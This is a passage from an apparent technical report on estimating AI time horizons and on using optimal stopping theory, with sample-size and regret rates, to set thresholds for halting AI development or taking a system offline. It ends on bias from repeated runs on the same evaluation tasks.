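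Guessed task lengths blur the scale itself, which is a different problem from having too few tasks. Ramdas and colleagues studied the case where an evaluator requests a run at one position and gets one slightly off. A blur smaller than the error that would exist without it doesn't change the rate. A larger blur turns a jump into a slope and removes the exponential advantage of adaptive search. With a blur of a tenth of the range, locating a jump to within a hundredth takes about 100 adaptive runs instead of 7, again ignoring constants. A straight crossing keeps its adaptive rate only if the curve is symmetric around the crossing for at least the width of the blur. Otherwise the crossing may shift. METR's case is harder in one way, because a wrongly labelled task keeps the same wrong label in all eight attempts.

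Recent evidence indicates that the logistic shape is wrong over part of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The relationship is close to linear over most of the scale, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model's crossing was in the flat part, it would be hard to tell from the data whether its horizon was 2 minutes or 30. Current frontier models are well past that part, but nobody can yet know whether the relationship flattens again among tasks that take weeks. Fithian recommends checking diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, particularly as benchmarks add longer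 tasks.

METR's November 2026 update adds tasks estimated to take humans far longer than any in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These should help to bracket the best models. But the human times for the new tasks are estimates, so they may make the upper end of the scale less precise. The full title of METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

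### A halt at two months

One proposal is to halt when METR's 50% horizon reaches two months, with an independent body deciding whether it has. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that a leading machine learning conference accepts. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but it is far more definite than OpenAI's verbal threshold for self-improvement, and a developer could commit to it in advance.

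The proposal would have to specify whether two months means full-time work, which is about 350 hours, or calendar time, which is about 1,460. The difference is two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace. METR measures the time people spend working on a task, so 350 hours is the more natural reading.

At the precision METR achieved for Mythos Preview, an estimate of 350 hours would have an interval from about three and a half weeks of work to five months. To halt in time, a developer would again need a buffer. Suppose METR measures the horizon every four months and the horizon doubles between measurements. Allowing for that growth halves the trigger, and allowing for sampling error at a 5% limit divides it by another 2.2. The developer would have to halt at an estimate of about 80 hours, or two weeks of work, roughly eight months before the trend reached 350 hours.

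A developer could check whether the horizon is past two months without locating it, by testing whether the model completes more than half of the tasks that take two months. If a 30% success rate is acceptable and a 50% rate requires a halt, 62 independent tasks would keep the chance of halting at 30% and the chance of failing to halt at 50% to about 5% each. But someone has to create and time those tasks, and timing one expert on each would take almost 22,000 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work.

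The tasks would also have to resemble the research that the threshold is meant to represent. Unlike writing a good paper, most of METR's earlier tasks were well defined and easy to check. In one open-ended task in the November update, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. A model could therefore reach a two-month horizon on checkable software tasks and still be unable to do two months of a researcher's work.

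## Learning a stopping rule from many past histories

The thresholds so far were taken as given, from a policy or from a proposal such as the two-month horizon. A developer choosing its own threshold must compare the payoff from halting now with the expected payoff from continuing, and optimal stopping theory provides the method.

Suppose a developer halfway through training sees a risk score x, the probability that the finished model will be dangerous. Halting now is worth 0.6, because the half-trained model still has some use. Continuing is worth 1 if the finished model is acceptable and 0 if it is dangerous. The expected value of continuing is therefore 1 − x, so the developer should halt when x is above 0.4.

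If all scores are equally likely, this rule earns 0.68 on average. Always halting earns 0.6, and always continuing earns 0.5.

With more than two dates, the value of continuing depends on how well the developer will decide later, so the calculation starts at the last date and works backwards. Let Gⱼ(x) be the payoff from stopping at date j in state x, and let Vⱼ(x) be the best expected payoff from that date onwards. At the last date, V equals G. At every earlier date,

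Vⱼ(x) = max{Gⱼ(x), E[Vⱼ₊₁(Xⱼ₊₁) | Xⱼ = x]}.

These are the Wald–Bellman equations. The second term in the brackets is the value of continuing, and the best rule stops the first time Gⱼ(x) is at least as large as that value.

For example, suppose the developer could also halt at an earlier date, before the score exists, for a payoff of 0.65. That is more than it would get by always halting at the next date or by never halting. The developer should still continue, because waiting for the score and then making the better choice is worth 0.68.

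### Picking the rule with the best record

The recursion requires the probability of every later state, which a developer rarely knows. Suppose the developer has only a score of unknown meaning and the records of M earlier projects, each showing how the score changed over time and how the model turned out. *On the rates of convergence of simulation-based optimization algorithms for optimal stopping* (Belomestny, 2010) analysed a method that works directly from such histories.

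The developer first chooses a family of rules, such as "halt when the score is above θ" for every possible θ. It applies each rule to the M histories, calculates the average payoff, and keeps the rule with the highest average. Then it applies that rule to N fresh histories to estimate the rule's expected payoff. The fresh histories are necessary because luck probably raised the winning rule's average on the original M.

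The histories have to be independent, come from the same process and continue to the last date. If the developer halted a past project, its record doesn't include what would have happened if it had continued. Belomestny's application was in finance, where analysts can simulate as many complete price histories as they want. *Data-driven optimal stopping* (2023) addresses the separate problem of learning from one long record.

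His numerical example was an option on the more valuable of two assets, with nine dates on which the owner could cash it in. The family of rules had only two adjustable numbers, which were the same at every date. The best rule in the family was worth about 7.96, compared with 8.07 for the best rule of any kind. More histories could not have closed this 1.4% gap, because it came from the choice of family.

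### How fast the regret shrinks

Regret is the expected payoff lost by using the learned rule instead of the best one. How fast it shrinks depends partly on how often stopping and continuing are nearly tied. Belomestny's margin condition requires that, at every date before the last and for all small δ,

P(stopping and continuing differ in value by at most δ) ≤ A · δ^α.

In the two-date example, the difference in value is |x − 0.4|, which is below δ with probability 2δ, so A = 2 and α = 1. Belomestny describes α = 1 as the most common case. This case corresponds to the straight crossing (k = 2) of the previous section if the score varies continuously around the tie. In general, α = 1/(k − 1), and a larger α means near-ties are rarer.

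If payoffs are bounded and the family contains a rule close enough to the best one, the regret shrinks at the rate

M^(−(1+α)/(2+α(1+ρ))).

The exponent ρ measures how rich the family of rules is. Each rule in the family is enclosed between a slightly stricter rule and a slightly looser one, which disagree with each other in at most a share δ of cases. As δ shrinks, the logarithm of the number of pairs needed to enclose every rule must grow no faster than δ^(−ρ). For a single cut-off, about 1/δ pairs are enough, and the logarithm of 1/δ grows more slowly than any power of 1/δ, so ρ can be arbitrarily close to zero. The same is true of any family with a fixed number of adjustable parameters.

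A developer might instead use a curved boundary in d measurements to separate stopping from continuing. With two dates, ρ is (d − 1)/γ, where γ is the smoothness of the boundary (roughly, how many times one can differentiate it). For more dates, Belomestny multiplies this by the number of dates before the last. This is unnecessarily pessimistic, because the logarithms for separate boundaries add up, which changes the constant but not the exponent. The theorem covers values of ρ up to 1.

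The table shows the order of magnitude of M for a regret of 0.01, with constants dropped and γ = 2 for the curved boundaries.

| Near-ties | Single cut-off (ρ near 0) | Boundary in two measurements (ρ = 1/2) | Boundary in three measurements (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very common (α near 0) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary (α = 1) | 1,000 | 3,200 | 10,000 |
| Very rare (α large) | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

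A developer with few histories should therefore prefer a simple family, unless it has good reason to think the best rule is complicated. If the family is too simple, the rate still holds, but only relative to the best rule in the family.

The theorem does not specify its constants, so the table cannot replace a calculation for a particular problem. In the two-date example, the standard large-sample approximation gives an average regret of 0.01 after about 50 histories. Measuring the chosen rule's average payoff with a standard error of 0.01 requires many more, about 740 fresh histories. Belomestny likewise recommends using fewer histories to choose the rule than to test it. For simple families with α = 1, he suggests making M, the number used to choose the rule, proportional to N^(3/4), where N is the number used to test it. For example, 10,000 test histories would go with about 1,000 for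 choosing.

Bayer, Belomestny and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized optimal stopping algorithms and their convergence analysis*, obtained the same exponent for rules that stop with a certain probability in each state. Randomizing makes the average payoff a smooth function of the rule, which is easier to maximize. They also studied a method that needs less computation because it chooses the rule for one date at a time, starting from the last. Their error bound for that method does not use a margin condition and shrinks only as 1/√M. The bound also grows with the number of dates, so doubling the dates requires at least four times as many histories to keep the same bound.

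### Why near-ties cost little

Belomestny proves that a rule's regret is the average total of the value differences at the points where the rule decides wrongly. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which is about AI agents deciding when to stop acquiring tools, proves a similar identity for each individual task. It concludes that developers should weight each mistake by the payoff it loses when they train a stopping rule.

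In the two-date example, a developer who sets the cut-off at 0.5 instead of 0.4 makes the wrong decision for one project in ten. The average loss in those projects is 0.05, so the regret is only 0.005. A cut-off of 0.45 halves both the number of mistakes and the average loss from each, which reduces the regret by three quarters.

More generally, suppose the developer's estimate of the value of continuing is wrong by ε. The error can reverse the decision only when the true values of stopping and continuing differ by less than ε. Such cases have a probability of at most A · ε^α, and a wrong decision in one loses at most ε in value, so the regret is at most A · ε^(1+α). Belomestny's earlier paper, *Pricing Bermudan options using nonparametric regression* (2009), gives a lower bound of the same order.

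The exponent for simple families follows from similar reasoning. Suppose a rule has regret r and disagrees with the best rule in a share m of histories. Only those histories help to tell the two rules apart, so the difference between their average payoffs has a sampling error of about √(m/M). The margin condition keeps m below roughly r^(α/(1+α)), because the disagreements cannot all be near-ties. The developer cannot reliably reject the worse rule until r is larger than the sampling error. Setting r equal to √(m/M) and solving gives

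r = M^(−(1+α)/(2+α)),

which is Belomestny's rate with ρ = 0. It is also the rate that Hanneke found for classifying random points.

This also explains why learning is slowest when near-ties are common. In an exact tie, both choices are equally good, and a large difference takes little data to detect. In the worst problems, most histories have differences of about 1/√M, which are just too small to detect but common enough for the losses from wrong choices to add up.

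Belomestny shows that no method can improve on this rate in general. His proof uses two dates and a final payoff of 0 or 1, as in the example. He constructs a set of problems whose best boundaries differ only in which of a row of small bumps are present. Near the bumps, stopping and continuing differ so little in value that the developer cannot reliably tell from M histories which bumps are present. Any method will therefore do badly on at least one of these problems, and its regret there has the same exponent, with ρ = (d − 1)/γ. The proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as did the lower limit on runs for a yes-or-no decision.

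### When a missed crossing is catastrophic

Now suppose that a dangerous finished model has a payoff of −99 instead of 0. The expected payoff from continuing becomes 1 − 100x, and the best cut-off falls from 0.4 to 0.004. A cut-off that is 0.1 too high now has a regret of 0.5, which is 100 times as much as before.

The margin condition still holds with α = 1, and a wrong decision in a near-tie still loses little. But near-ties now cover a tiny part of the scale. The expected payoffs of stopping and continuing differ by less than 0.1 in only 0.2% of projects, compared with 20% in the original example. Two models with almost the same risk score can therefore have very different expected payoffs, so a developer should not assume that a mistake does little harm because the score was close to the cut-off.

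The histories are also much less informative. Of 1,000 past projects, only about four will score below 0.004, and probably none of those will have ended badly. The rule with the best record will continue every project that scores below the lowest score that led to a disaster, typically around 0.04. Its average regret is about 0.085. Always halting would have a regret of only 0.0008, because so few projects score low enough to be worth continuing. Reducing the learned rule's regret to 0.01 takes about 6,500 histories instead of 50, and doing better than always halting takes tens of thousands.

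Testing the rule on fresh histories may not reveal the problem. With 1,000 fresh histories, there is an even chance that none contains a disaster below the learned cut-off, because the lowest-scoring disaster among all 2,000 histories is equally likely to be in either set. If none does, the test makes the rule look better than always halting.

None of this contradicts Belomestny's theorem. The payoffs are bounded, so the regret eventually shrinks at the stated rate, but the constants depend on the largest payoff. *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (2025) shows this dependence for a decision-maker who faces the same problem T times and learns from earlier rounds. If payoffs are bounded by B and each round has n observations, the total regret is at most of order B√(nT log T), or B√(n log T / T) per round on average. Offsetting a hundredfold increase in B therefore takes roughly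 10,000 times as many rounds. For a related problem in which the decision-maker learns the distributions from background information, *Contextual Learning for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives a sufficient sample size that grows with the fourth power of the largest payoff. Both results are upper bounds, so easier problems may need far less data.

These guarantees do not apply if losses have no upper limit. Belomestny can replace the bound on payoffs with the weaker requirement that all their moments are finite, meaning the average payoff, the average squared payoff, and so on for every power. Losses with a power-law tail do not meet this requirement. For example, if the chance of a loss greater than y falls as y^(−1.5), the average loss is finite but its variance is infinite. The error in an average over M histories then shrinks only as M^(−1/3). Ignoring constant factors, even comparing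 two fixed rules to within 0.01 would take a million histories.

A developer can restore the bound by treating all losses above some level as equally bad, but that level then largely determines the rule. Raising the loss assigned to a dangerous model from 99 to 999 lowers the best cut-off from 0.004 to 0.0004. If the worst outcome has never happened, the developer cannot learn from past histories how bad it would be.

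### When one or a few samples are enough

Under stronger assumptions, a decision-maker can learn to stop well from very little data. Russo, Zeevi and Zhang (2021), in *Learning to Stop with Surprisingly Few Samples*, studied a seller who receives one independent offer per period for a single item and cannot return to an offer after rejecting it. Each period of waiting multiplies the value of a sale by γ, a number slightly below 1 (unrelated to the smoothness γ above). If the seller knows the distribution of offers, the best rule is to accept the first offer X that reaches a threshold S, where

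S = γ · E[max(X, S)].

This is the Wald–Bellman recursion for an endless sequence, in which every date looks the same.

The seller in the paper knows the shape of the distribution but not its centre, θ. The density is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|^s), where s is known. Setting s = 2 gives a bell curve, and smaller values give heavier tails. The seller lets the first N offers pass, uses them to estimate θ, calculates S as if the estimate were exact, and then accepts the first offer that reaches S.

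Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of periods the seller can afford to wait. If s is between 1/2 and 1, observing a single offer is enough, in the sense that the share of the best possible value lost goes to zero as H grows. If s is above 1, the critical number of offers is of the order

[(ln H)^(1 − 1/s) / ln ln H]².

This never grows faster than (ln H)², which is 85 for a horizon of 10,000 periods and 191 for a million. In simulations where offers followed a bell curve, a sample of (ln H)² offers was enough for the rule to perform well. The seller must also keep N much smaller than H, so that learning takes up only a small part of the available time.

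If N grows more slowly than the critical number, the seller loses half the attainable value in the limit. About half the time, the estimate of θ is too low, and the seller accepts a slightly worse offer slightly too soon. The rest of the time it is too high, and the seller waits for an offer that probably won't arrive before the delay has destroyed nearly all the value.

Heavier tails make overestimation less harmful. On a bell curve, about one offer in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the mean, but only one in 4,300 is more than three and a half above it. Overestimating the mean by half a standard deviation would make the seller wait almost six times as long. With an exponential distribution, the same mistake makes the wait only about 1.6 times as long. A heavy tail also makes θ harder to estimate, but the greater tolerance for errors outweighs that difficulty.

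The result does not carry over to catastrophic losses. Extreme values help the seller because they are unusually good offers, and the worst outcome is getting nothing for the item. A developer who misses a crossing can lose many times what the project was worth, and a heavier tail of losses makes such a loss more likely.

The method also relies heavily on the known shape. The seller can estimate the centre from one ordinary offer, then use the formula to calculate the whole tail, including offers far larger than any seen so far. In preliminary simulations, Russo and colleagues found that the method also worked with very little data when s was unknown. They caution that it may not work as well when no shape is assumed, because typical observations then reveal very little about the tail. A developer whose past projects all ended harmlessly faces the same difficulty, unless it has a well-supported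 model of how ordinary results relate to rare disasters.

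## Estimating a stopping barrier from one long record

Belomestny's method needs many independent histories, but sometimes there is only one long record of a process that keeps returning to the same levels. In *Data-driven optimal stopping*, Christensen, Dexheimer and Strauch worked out how long you must watch such a process to choose a good stopping level.

Their problem comes from forestry. The volume of timber in a forest rises and falls at random, and the owner harvests when it reaches a chosen level x, the stopping barrier. Each harvest pays g(x) and resets the volume to zero, and the cycle repeats. The owner knows what each harvest would pay but not how the forest grows. Christensen and Strauch (2019) studied an earlier version of the problem in *Nonparametric learning for impulse control problems*. They acknowledge that the forestry story is not wholly convincing, since their "volume"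 can fall below zero.

Over a short time dt, the volume X changes by

dX = b(X) dt + dW,

where b(X) is the average trend at the current level and dW is a random jolt with variance dt. The function b is unknown, but far from zero it must always pull the process back with at least some minimum strength. The process therefore settles into a stable pattern, in which it spends a fixed long-run share of its time around each level.

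Let ξ(x) be the average time the process takes to climb from zero to x. Over a long period, the owner harvests about once every ξ(x) units of time and earns

g(x)/ξ(x)

per unit of time. The best barrier is the x that maximises this ratio, and no more complicated stopping rule can earn more in the long run.

For example, suppose b(x) = −x/2, so the long-run distribution is standard normal. The process takes about 4.2 units of time on average to reach level 1, 21 to reach level 2, and 174 to reach level 3. If a harvest at level x yields x − 0.5, the best barrier is about 1.125, which yields 0.122 per unit of time. A barrier at 0.7 yields 0.082 because the harvests are small, and a barrier at 2 yields 0.072 because they are rare.

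### From the record to a barrier

Someone who knew the long-run pattern could calculate the waiting time from

ξ(x) = 2 ∫ F(y)/ρ(y) dy, with the integral running from 0 to x.

Here F(y) is the share of time the process spends below y, and ρ(y) is the density of time it spends around y. Levels the process rarely visits have a small ρ, so they add a lot to the time needed to climb past them.

The owner can estimate both quantities by leaving the forest alone for a time T and recording its volume continuously:

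1. For each level y, calculate the share of the record spent below y. This estimates F(y).
2. Calculate the share of the record spent in a narrow window around y, with a width proportional to T^(−1/2), and divide it by the width. This estimates ρ(y).
3. Put both estimates into the formula for ξ. If the estimate of ρ or ξ is implausibly small, replace it with a minimum value chosen in advance, so that the formula never divides by a number near zero.
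4. Choose the barrier that maximises g(x) divided by the estimated ξ(x), within a range known to contain the best barrier.

This is a plug-in estimator, meaning that it puts estimates into a formula that would give the exact answer if the estimates were correct. The owner does not have to tune the window width to the forest.

The errors in F and ρ shrink as T^(−1/2), the same rate as if the owner knew everything about b except a few numbers. This rate depends on having a continuous record. Christensen and Strauch note that the statistical results change when observations are far apart in time.

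The regret per unit of time is at most twice the largest error in the estimated payoff curve, so it shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/2).

T is a length of time, not a number of observations, so whether a record counts as long depends on how quickly the process becomes nearly independent of its past values. In the example, a record of length T determines the average level of the process about as precisely as T/4 independent observations would. Recording the volume twice as often would add little precision.

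### The shape of the peak

The regret can shrink much faster if the payoff curve falls off clearly on both sides of its peak. Christensen, Dexheimer and Strauch express this as a margin condition with an exponent β (unrelated to the error limit β in Wald's test). For all small Δ, every barrier whose payoff per unit of time is within Δ of the maximum must lie within a distance of about

Δ^β

of a best barrier. There may be several best barriers, but only finitely many. A larger β makes the best barrier easier to find, because fewer barriers come close to the maximum.

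When the payoff has an ordinary rounded peak, a barrier at distance d from the best one loses about c·d², for some constant c. The loss is below Δ when d is below √(Δ/c), so β is 1/2. In the forest example, a barrier 0.1 too high or too low loses about 1% of the best payoff, and one 0.2 away loses about 4–5%.

At a sharp corner, the payoff falls in a straight line on either side, and the loss is about c·d. The loss is below Δ when d is below Δ/c, so β = 1. A corner can occur if a buyer pays for only one unit of timber per harvest, however much the owner cuts. The owner's payoff then rises until the barrier reaches 1 and falls immediately afterwards. A very flat peak, where the loss grows as d⁴, has β = 1/4.

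Corners are less common than they may seem from the theory. Under the paper's assumptions, the waiting time ξ is a smooth function of the barrier, so a corner in the payoff per unit of time has to come from a corner in g. If g has a continuous second derivative, β cannot be greater than 1/2 at a best barrier inside the permitted range.

### How long to watch

Christensen, Dexheimer and Strauch prove that the expected regret shrinks at these rates:

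- in general, without a margin condition: T^(−1/2)
- with β below 1: T^(−1/(2−2β))
- with β of 1 or more: exponentially in T.

For an ordinary rounded peak, the second rate is 1/T. They also give the length of record that keeps regret below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For β below 1, it is enough that

T ≥ 4C² · (e/ε)^(2−2β) · ln(1/δ) / (1 − β),

where e is about 2.718 and C is a constant of at least 1. For β of 1 or more, the required time grows only as ln(1/ε), and without a margin condition it grows as 1/ε². The table leaves out the constants and the factor for δ.

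| Peak | β | Relative time for a regret of 0.01 | Relative time for a regret of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin condition | – | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Very flat | 1/4 | 1,300 | 42,000 |
| Rounded | 1/2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Between rounded and sharp | 3/4 | 40 | 130 |
| Sharp corner | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The omitted constants can differ between rows, so the table is most useful for comparing times within a row. Reducing regret tenfold requires a record 100 times as long without a margin condition, but only ten times as long at a rounded peak. Increasing confidence by reducing δ from 5% to 1% lengthens the record by only about half.

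The paper does not give a numerical value for C, so we cannot use the formula to calculate how long to watch a particular process. Even with C at its minimum of 1, the formula requires a record of about 6,500 time units to keep regret below 0.01 with 95% probability at a rounded peak. In the forest example, a large-sample approximation suggests that about 100 time units would be enough. The formula requires a much longer record because it has to cover the worst process and payoff in a large class.

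The same approximation gives an average regret of about 0.26/T for the forest. The owner would therefore need to watch for about 210 time units to reduce the average loss to about 1% of the best payoff. That is about 40 times as long as the forest takes, on average, to grow from zero to the best barrier.

### Why the estimate improves on itself

The faster rates arise because the estimator compares nearby barriers, where its errors are almost the same. Suppose the chosen barrier loses at most Δ. By the margin condition, it is within about Δ^β of a best barrier. Its estimated payoff is at least as high as that best barrier's, so its loss is at most the difference between the estimation errors at the two barriers. Over a short distance d, the error changes by only about d·T^(−1/2), so the loss is at most about Δ^β·T^(−1/2).

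This new limit may be much smaller than Δ. For example, with a rounded peak and a record of length 10,000, and ignoring constants, the general rate limits the loss to 0.01, so the chosen barrier is within 0.1 of the best one. The loss is then at most 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which puts the barrier within about 0.03 of the best one and so limits the loss to about 0.0003. Repeating the argument brings the limit down to 0.0001, or 1/T, where it stops improving.

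The errors are random, so the proof also has to allow for unlucky records. It uses "peeling", which divides the possible losses into layers and doubles the limit on the loss (strictly, on a power of the loss) from one layer to the next. Larger losses are so improbable that the bound on each layer's contribution to the average is at most half the bound for the previous layer. The total is therefore at most a constant times the smallest limit.

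Losses too large for the margin condition need a separate argument. If the condition holds only for losses below Δ₀, the part of the regret bound that covers larger losses grows in proportion to 1/Δ₀ at a rounded peak. If a second peak, far from the best one, is only 0.001 lower, the condition holds only for losses below 0.001, and the owner may need a very long record before the fast rate becomes useful.

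Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control*, reached the same exponent independently for decisions made in discrete steps. Their main argument fits in a few lines. Let d be the distance from the chosen action to the best one. If the estimation error changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, the loss is at most Λd. If the true payoff falls away from its peak at least as fast as G·d^p, the loss is also at least G·d^p. Both can hold only if

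d ≤ (Λ/G)^(1/(p−1)),

and the loss is then at most of order Λ^(p/(p−1)). With p = 1/β and Λ of order n^(−1/2), this gives n^(−1/(2−2β)).

Their argument also explains the exponential rate at a corner. When p = 1, the loss is at most Λd and at least G·d. If Λ is smaller than G, both limits can hold only when d is zero, so the estimated barrier is exactly the best one. An error therefore requires the slope error Λ to be at least G, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the record grows.

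If errors at neighbouring barriers are unrelated, the fast rates disappear and Wang, Blanchet and Glynn guarantee only a rate of n^(−1/2). A developer who tested each candidate threshold on a separate batch of data could have this problem, whereas one long record provides related estimates for every barrier.

### What no method can improve on

Christensen, Dexheimer and Strauch prove that T^(−1/2) is the minimax rate in the general case. They construct two forests that grow identically up to some level. Above that level, the second forest has an extra downward pull of order T^(−1/2), which is too weak to detect reliably in a record of length T. Each forest's payoff curve has one peak below that level and one above it, but which peak is higher depends on the forest. Any method will therefore choose the wrong peak too often in at least one of the forests, and lose an amount of order T^(−1/2).

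Both peaks in this construction are sharp corners. The difficulty comes from two distant barriers with almost equal payoffs, not from a flat peak. An owner who plots payoffs only near the estimated best barrier could see a sharp corner and wrongly expect the exponential rate.

For β between 0 and 1, the proof compares two forests that differ only below zero, where one recovers slightly more slowly. This difference changes the average waiting time for every barrier and moves the best barrier by a distance of order T^(−β/(2−2β)). Using one forest's best barrier in the other causes a loss of order T^(−1/(2−2β)), which matches the upper bound.

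The upper and lower bounds match only in a limited sense. A small change in b can destroy the exact shape that the margin condition requires, so it is hard to find one payoff function that meets the condition for both forests. The lower bound therefore covers a slightly larger class, which also includes payoff functions close to ones that meet the condition. The upper bound extends to this class in probability, meaning that regret is rarely much larger than T^(−1/(2−2β)). The lower bounds hold only for sufficiently large T, and there is none for β of 1 or more, so the exponential rate is guaranteed but not shown to be the best possible.

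The paper also reports simulations of the process with b(x) = −x/2. The payoff functions were chosen to put the best barrier at exactly 1 and give β values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Records ranged from about 20 to about 3,000 time units for the first three values of β, and from 100 to 600 for β = 1. Each combination of length and β was simulated 50 times.

Regret fell faster for larger β, and at β = 1 its logarithm fell in a straight line as T grew, as the theory predicts. These results support the ordering of the rates more than their exact values, because the paper gives no fitted slopes to compare with the predicted −2/3, −1 and −2. The tests also covered only one process and used payoff functions built from the true waiting times, which a real decision-maker would not know.

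### Learning while stopping

So far, the owner has watched an untouched forest before harvesting. An owner who harvests from the start never learns how the forest grows above the current barrier, because each harvest at the barrier prevents the forest from growing beyond it. The forest might grow very quickly there, and a higher barrier might be much better.

Christensen and Strauch solve this by alternating between exploitation and exploration periods. During exploitation, the owner harvests at the estimated best barrier. During exploration, the owner lets the forest grow to the highest level worth considering and return to zero, which provides data but earns nothing. If exploration takes up about T^(2/3) of the first T units of time, the average regret per unit of time shrinks as T^(−1/3).

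With a margin condition, the best exploration time for this strategy is of order T^((2−2β)/(3−2β)), which is √T at a rounded peak. An owner must know β to calculate this time. Christensen, Dexheimer and Strauch leave it to future research to find a method that adapts to an unknown β. They also prove that, without a margin condition, every strategy of this general kind has a total regret of at least order √T in the worst case. This strategy guarantees only a regret of order T^(2/3), so a better guarantee may be possible.

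Some stopping problems provide the missing data without extra sampling. *Learning Optimal Search Strategies* (Ankirchner and Thiel, 2026) studies a driver who looks for a parking space near the same destination every day. The best rule is to ignore free spaces until some point b* before the destination, and then take the first one. If free spaces are equally common everywhere, a driver who follows this rule passes the destination without parking on half of all days. On those days, the driver sees how many free spaces there were along the whole approach, including the stretch after b*.

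Ankirchner and Thiel's method uses these days to update the rule, and its total regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of days. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Logarithmic growth fits a rounded peak, because a regret of order 1/n on day n adds up to about ln n. Their driver can tolerate mistakes while learning, since passing the destination only means a longer walk.

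### Applying the theory to safety evaluations

A narrow search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no work that applies these theorems to AI evaluation. The closest papers deal with other decisions. Pilditch's optstop uses the width of an interval to determine when to stop collecting evaluation results, and does not weigh the payoff from stopping a model against that from continuing. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) sets the answer quality above which a model stops revising. The best threshold rises as quality becomes more important relative to the computing needed for another revision. This threshold is a barrier based on a tradeoff, but it governs how much computing to use on an answer, not whether a model is safe.

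The forest theory fits training poorly. One record of the forest contains enough data to estimate F and ρ because the forest returns to each level many times. An agent whose success rate rises from 1% to 30% during training may pass each level only once, so its record may provide only one measurement of how long it takes to get from 20% to 30%. Recording that climb in more detail does not help much, because a second training run could climb at a different speed.

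Monitoring a deployed system could be a better fit. The rate of harmful outputs might fluctuate around a stable level as users and attackers change their behaviour. The developer might take the system offline when the rate reaches some barrier, fix it and restart it. If each stop at level x costs c(x), including any harm from letting the rate rise that far, the developer would want to minimise c(x)/ξ(x). This is the forest problem with costs in place of payoffs. The theorems would need to be adapted somewhat, because they require a payoff that is positive for some barriers. The system would also have to return to the same state after every restart and keep following the same b while attackers learn.

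Measurement error also biases the estimate. The forest owner sees the exact volume at every moment, but a developer has to estimate a success rate from a limited number of runs, and this noise makes extreme levels look more common than they are. If each reading in the forest example had an independent error with half the standard deviation of the process itself, the plug-in formula would converge to a waiting time of about 100 for level 3, when the true figure is 174. A longer record would not correct this bias. The developer would need more runs per reading or a method that models the noise.

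A developer also cannot explore as the forest owner does. The owner sometimes lets the forest grow past the current barrier to learn whether a higher one would be better. A developer who did the same would have to let a model's danger rise past the level at which the developer currently thinks a halt is warranted. The developer could collect such data in simulations or a secure test environment, but would then have to show that the process behaves the same way outside them.

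The long-run average is the wrong objective if one mistake can end the series. The theory assumes that the process starts afresh after every stop, so the forest owner can make up for a bad harvest over the next hundred. It also assumes that the payoff has a limit, and in the general bound the required time grows with the square of that limit, as the number of rounds did for repeated stopping problems. A developer facing a possible catastrophe may not have that much time or a second attempt.

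These theorems therefore do not give the number of runs needed for any AI safety evaluation. Their constants have no numerical values, they express the amount of data as time spent watching a process, and most of their assumptions fail during training. They are more useful for showing which errors matter. If the payoff has a rounded peak, as in the two-date example, small errors in placing a threshold reduce the payoff only slightly, so further precision soon adds little. A developer should worry more about a very different threshold that might be almost as good or better, because data from near the current threshold may provide little information about it.

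### How the three exponents are related

The margin conditions for locating a crossing, for learning from many histories and for finding a barrier describe the same feature in different ways. Suppose the difference in value between stopping and continuing grows as |x − t|^(k−1) near the best cut-off t, and states x are spread smoothly around it. Belomestny's exponent α is then 1/(k − 1). Misplacing the cut-off by d loses an amount of order d^k, which is the difference in value added up over the misjudged states. A loss below Δ therefore means that d is below about Δ^(1/k), so

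β = 1/k and α = β/(1 − β).

The exponents match, but the regret from one long record shrinks faster than the regret from independent histories. With independent histories, only the few that fall between two nearby cut-offs help to compare them. In the forest problem, the waiting time for each barrier depends on how the process behaves at every level below it, so the whole lower part of the record helps to estimate the slope of the payoff curve at that barrier. The resulting rate is the same as for a search that places its runs adaptively near the crossing, even though the owner only observes the process.

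The table is for a family of rules with a single cut-off. M is the number of histories and T is a length of time, so the table's last two columns show only how quickly regret shrinks as each kind of data grows.

| Shape of the payoff near the best cut-off | k | α | β | Regret from M independent histories | Regret from one record of length T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp corner | 1 | infinite | 1 | M^(−1) | exponential in T |
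| Rounded peak | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | M^(−2/3) | T^(−1) |
| Flatter peak | 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | M^(−3/5) | T^(−3/4) |
| Very flat peak | 4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | M^(−4/7) | T^(−2/3) |
| Limit of ever flatter peaks | infinite | 0 | 0 | M^(−1/2) | T^(−1/2) |

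## When more runs do not help

All of these rates assume that each new run adds independent, correctly scored evidence about the quantity that matters. If it does not, part of the error remains however many runs the developer pays for. Suppose a flaw in the evaluation shifts every estimate by a fixed amount b. The typical total error is then

√(p(1 − p)/n + b²).

In the agent example, with a true success rate of 20% and a shift of five percentage points, the total error is 5.7 points after 200 runs and 5.0 points after 20,000.

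### Repeated attempts at the same tasks

Evaluators often run each task several times. Runs on the same task tend to have the same result, because some tasks are easy for the model and others are hard. Let ρ be the correlation between two runs on the same task, which equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. ρ is 0 if every task has the same success rate, and 1 if the model always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest.

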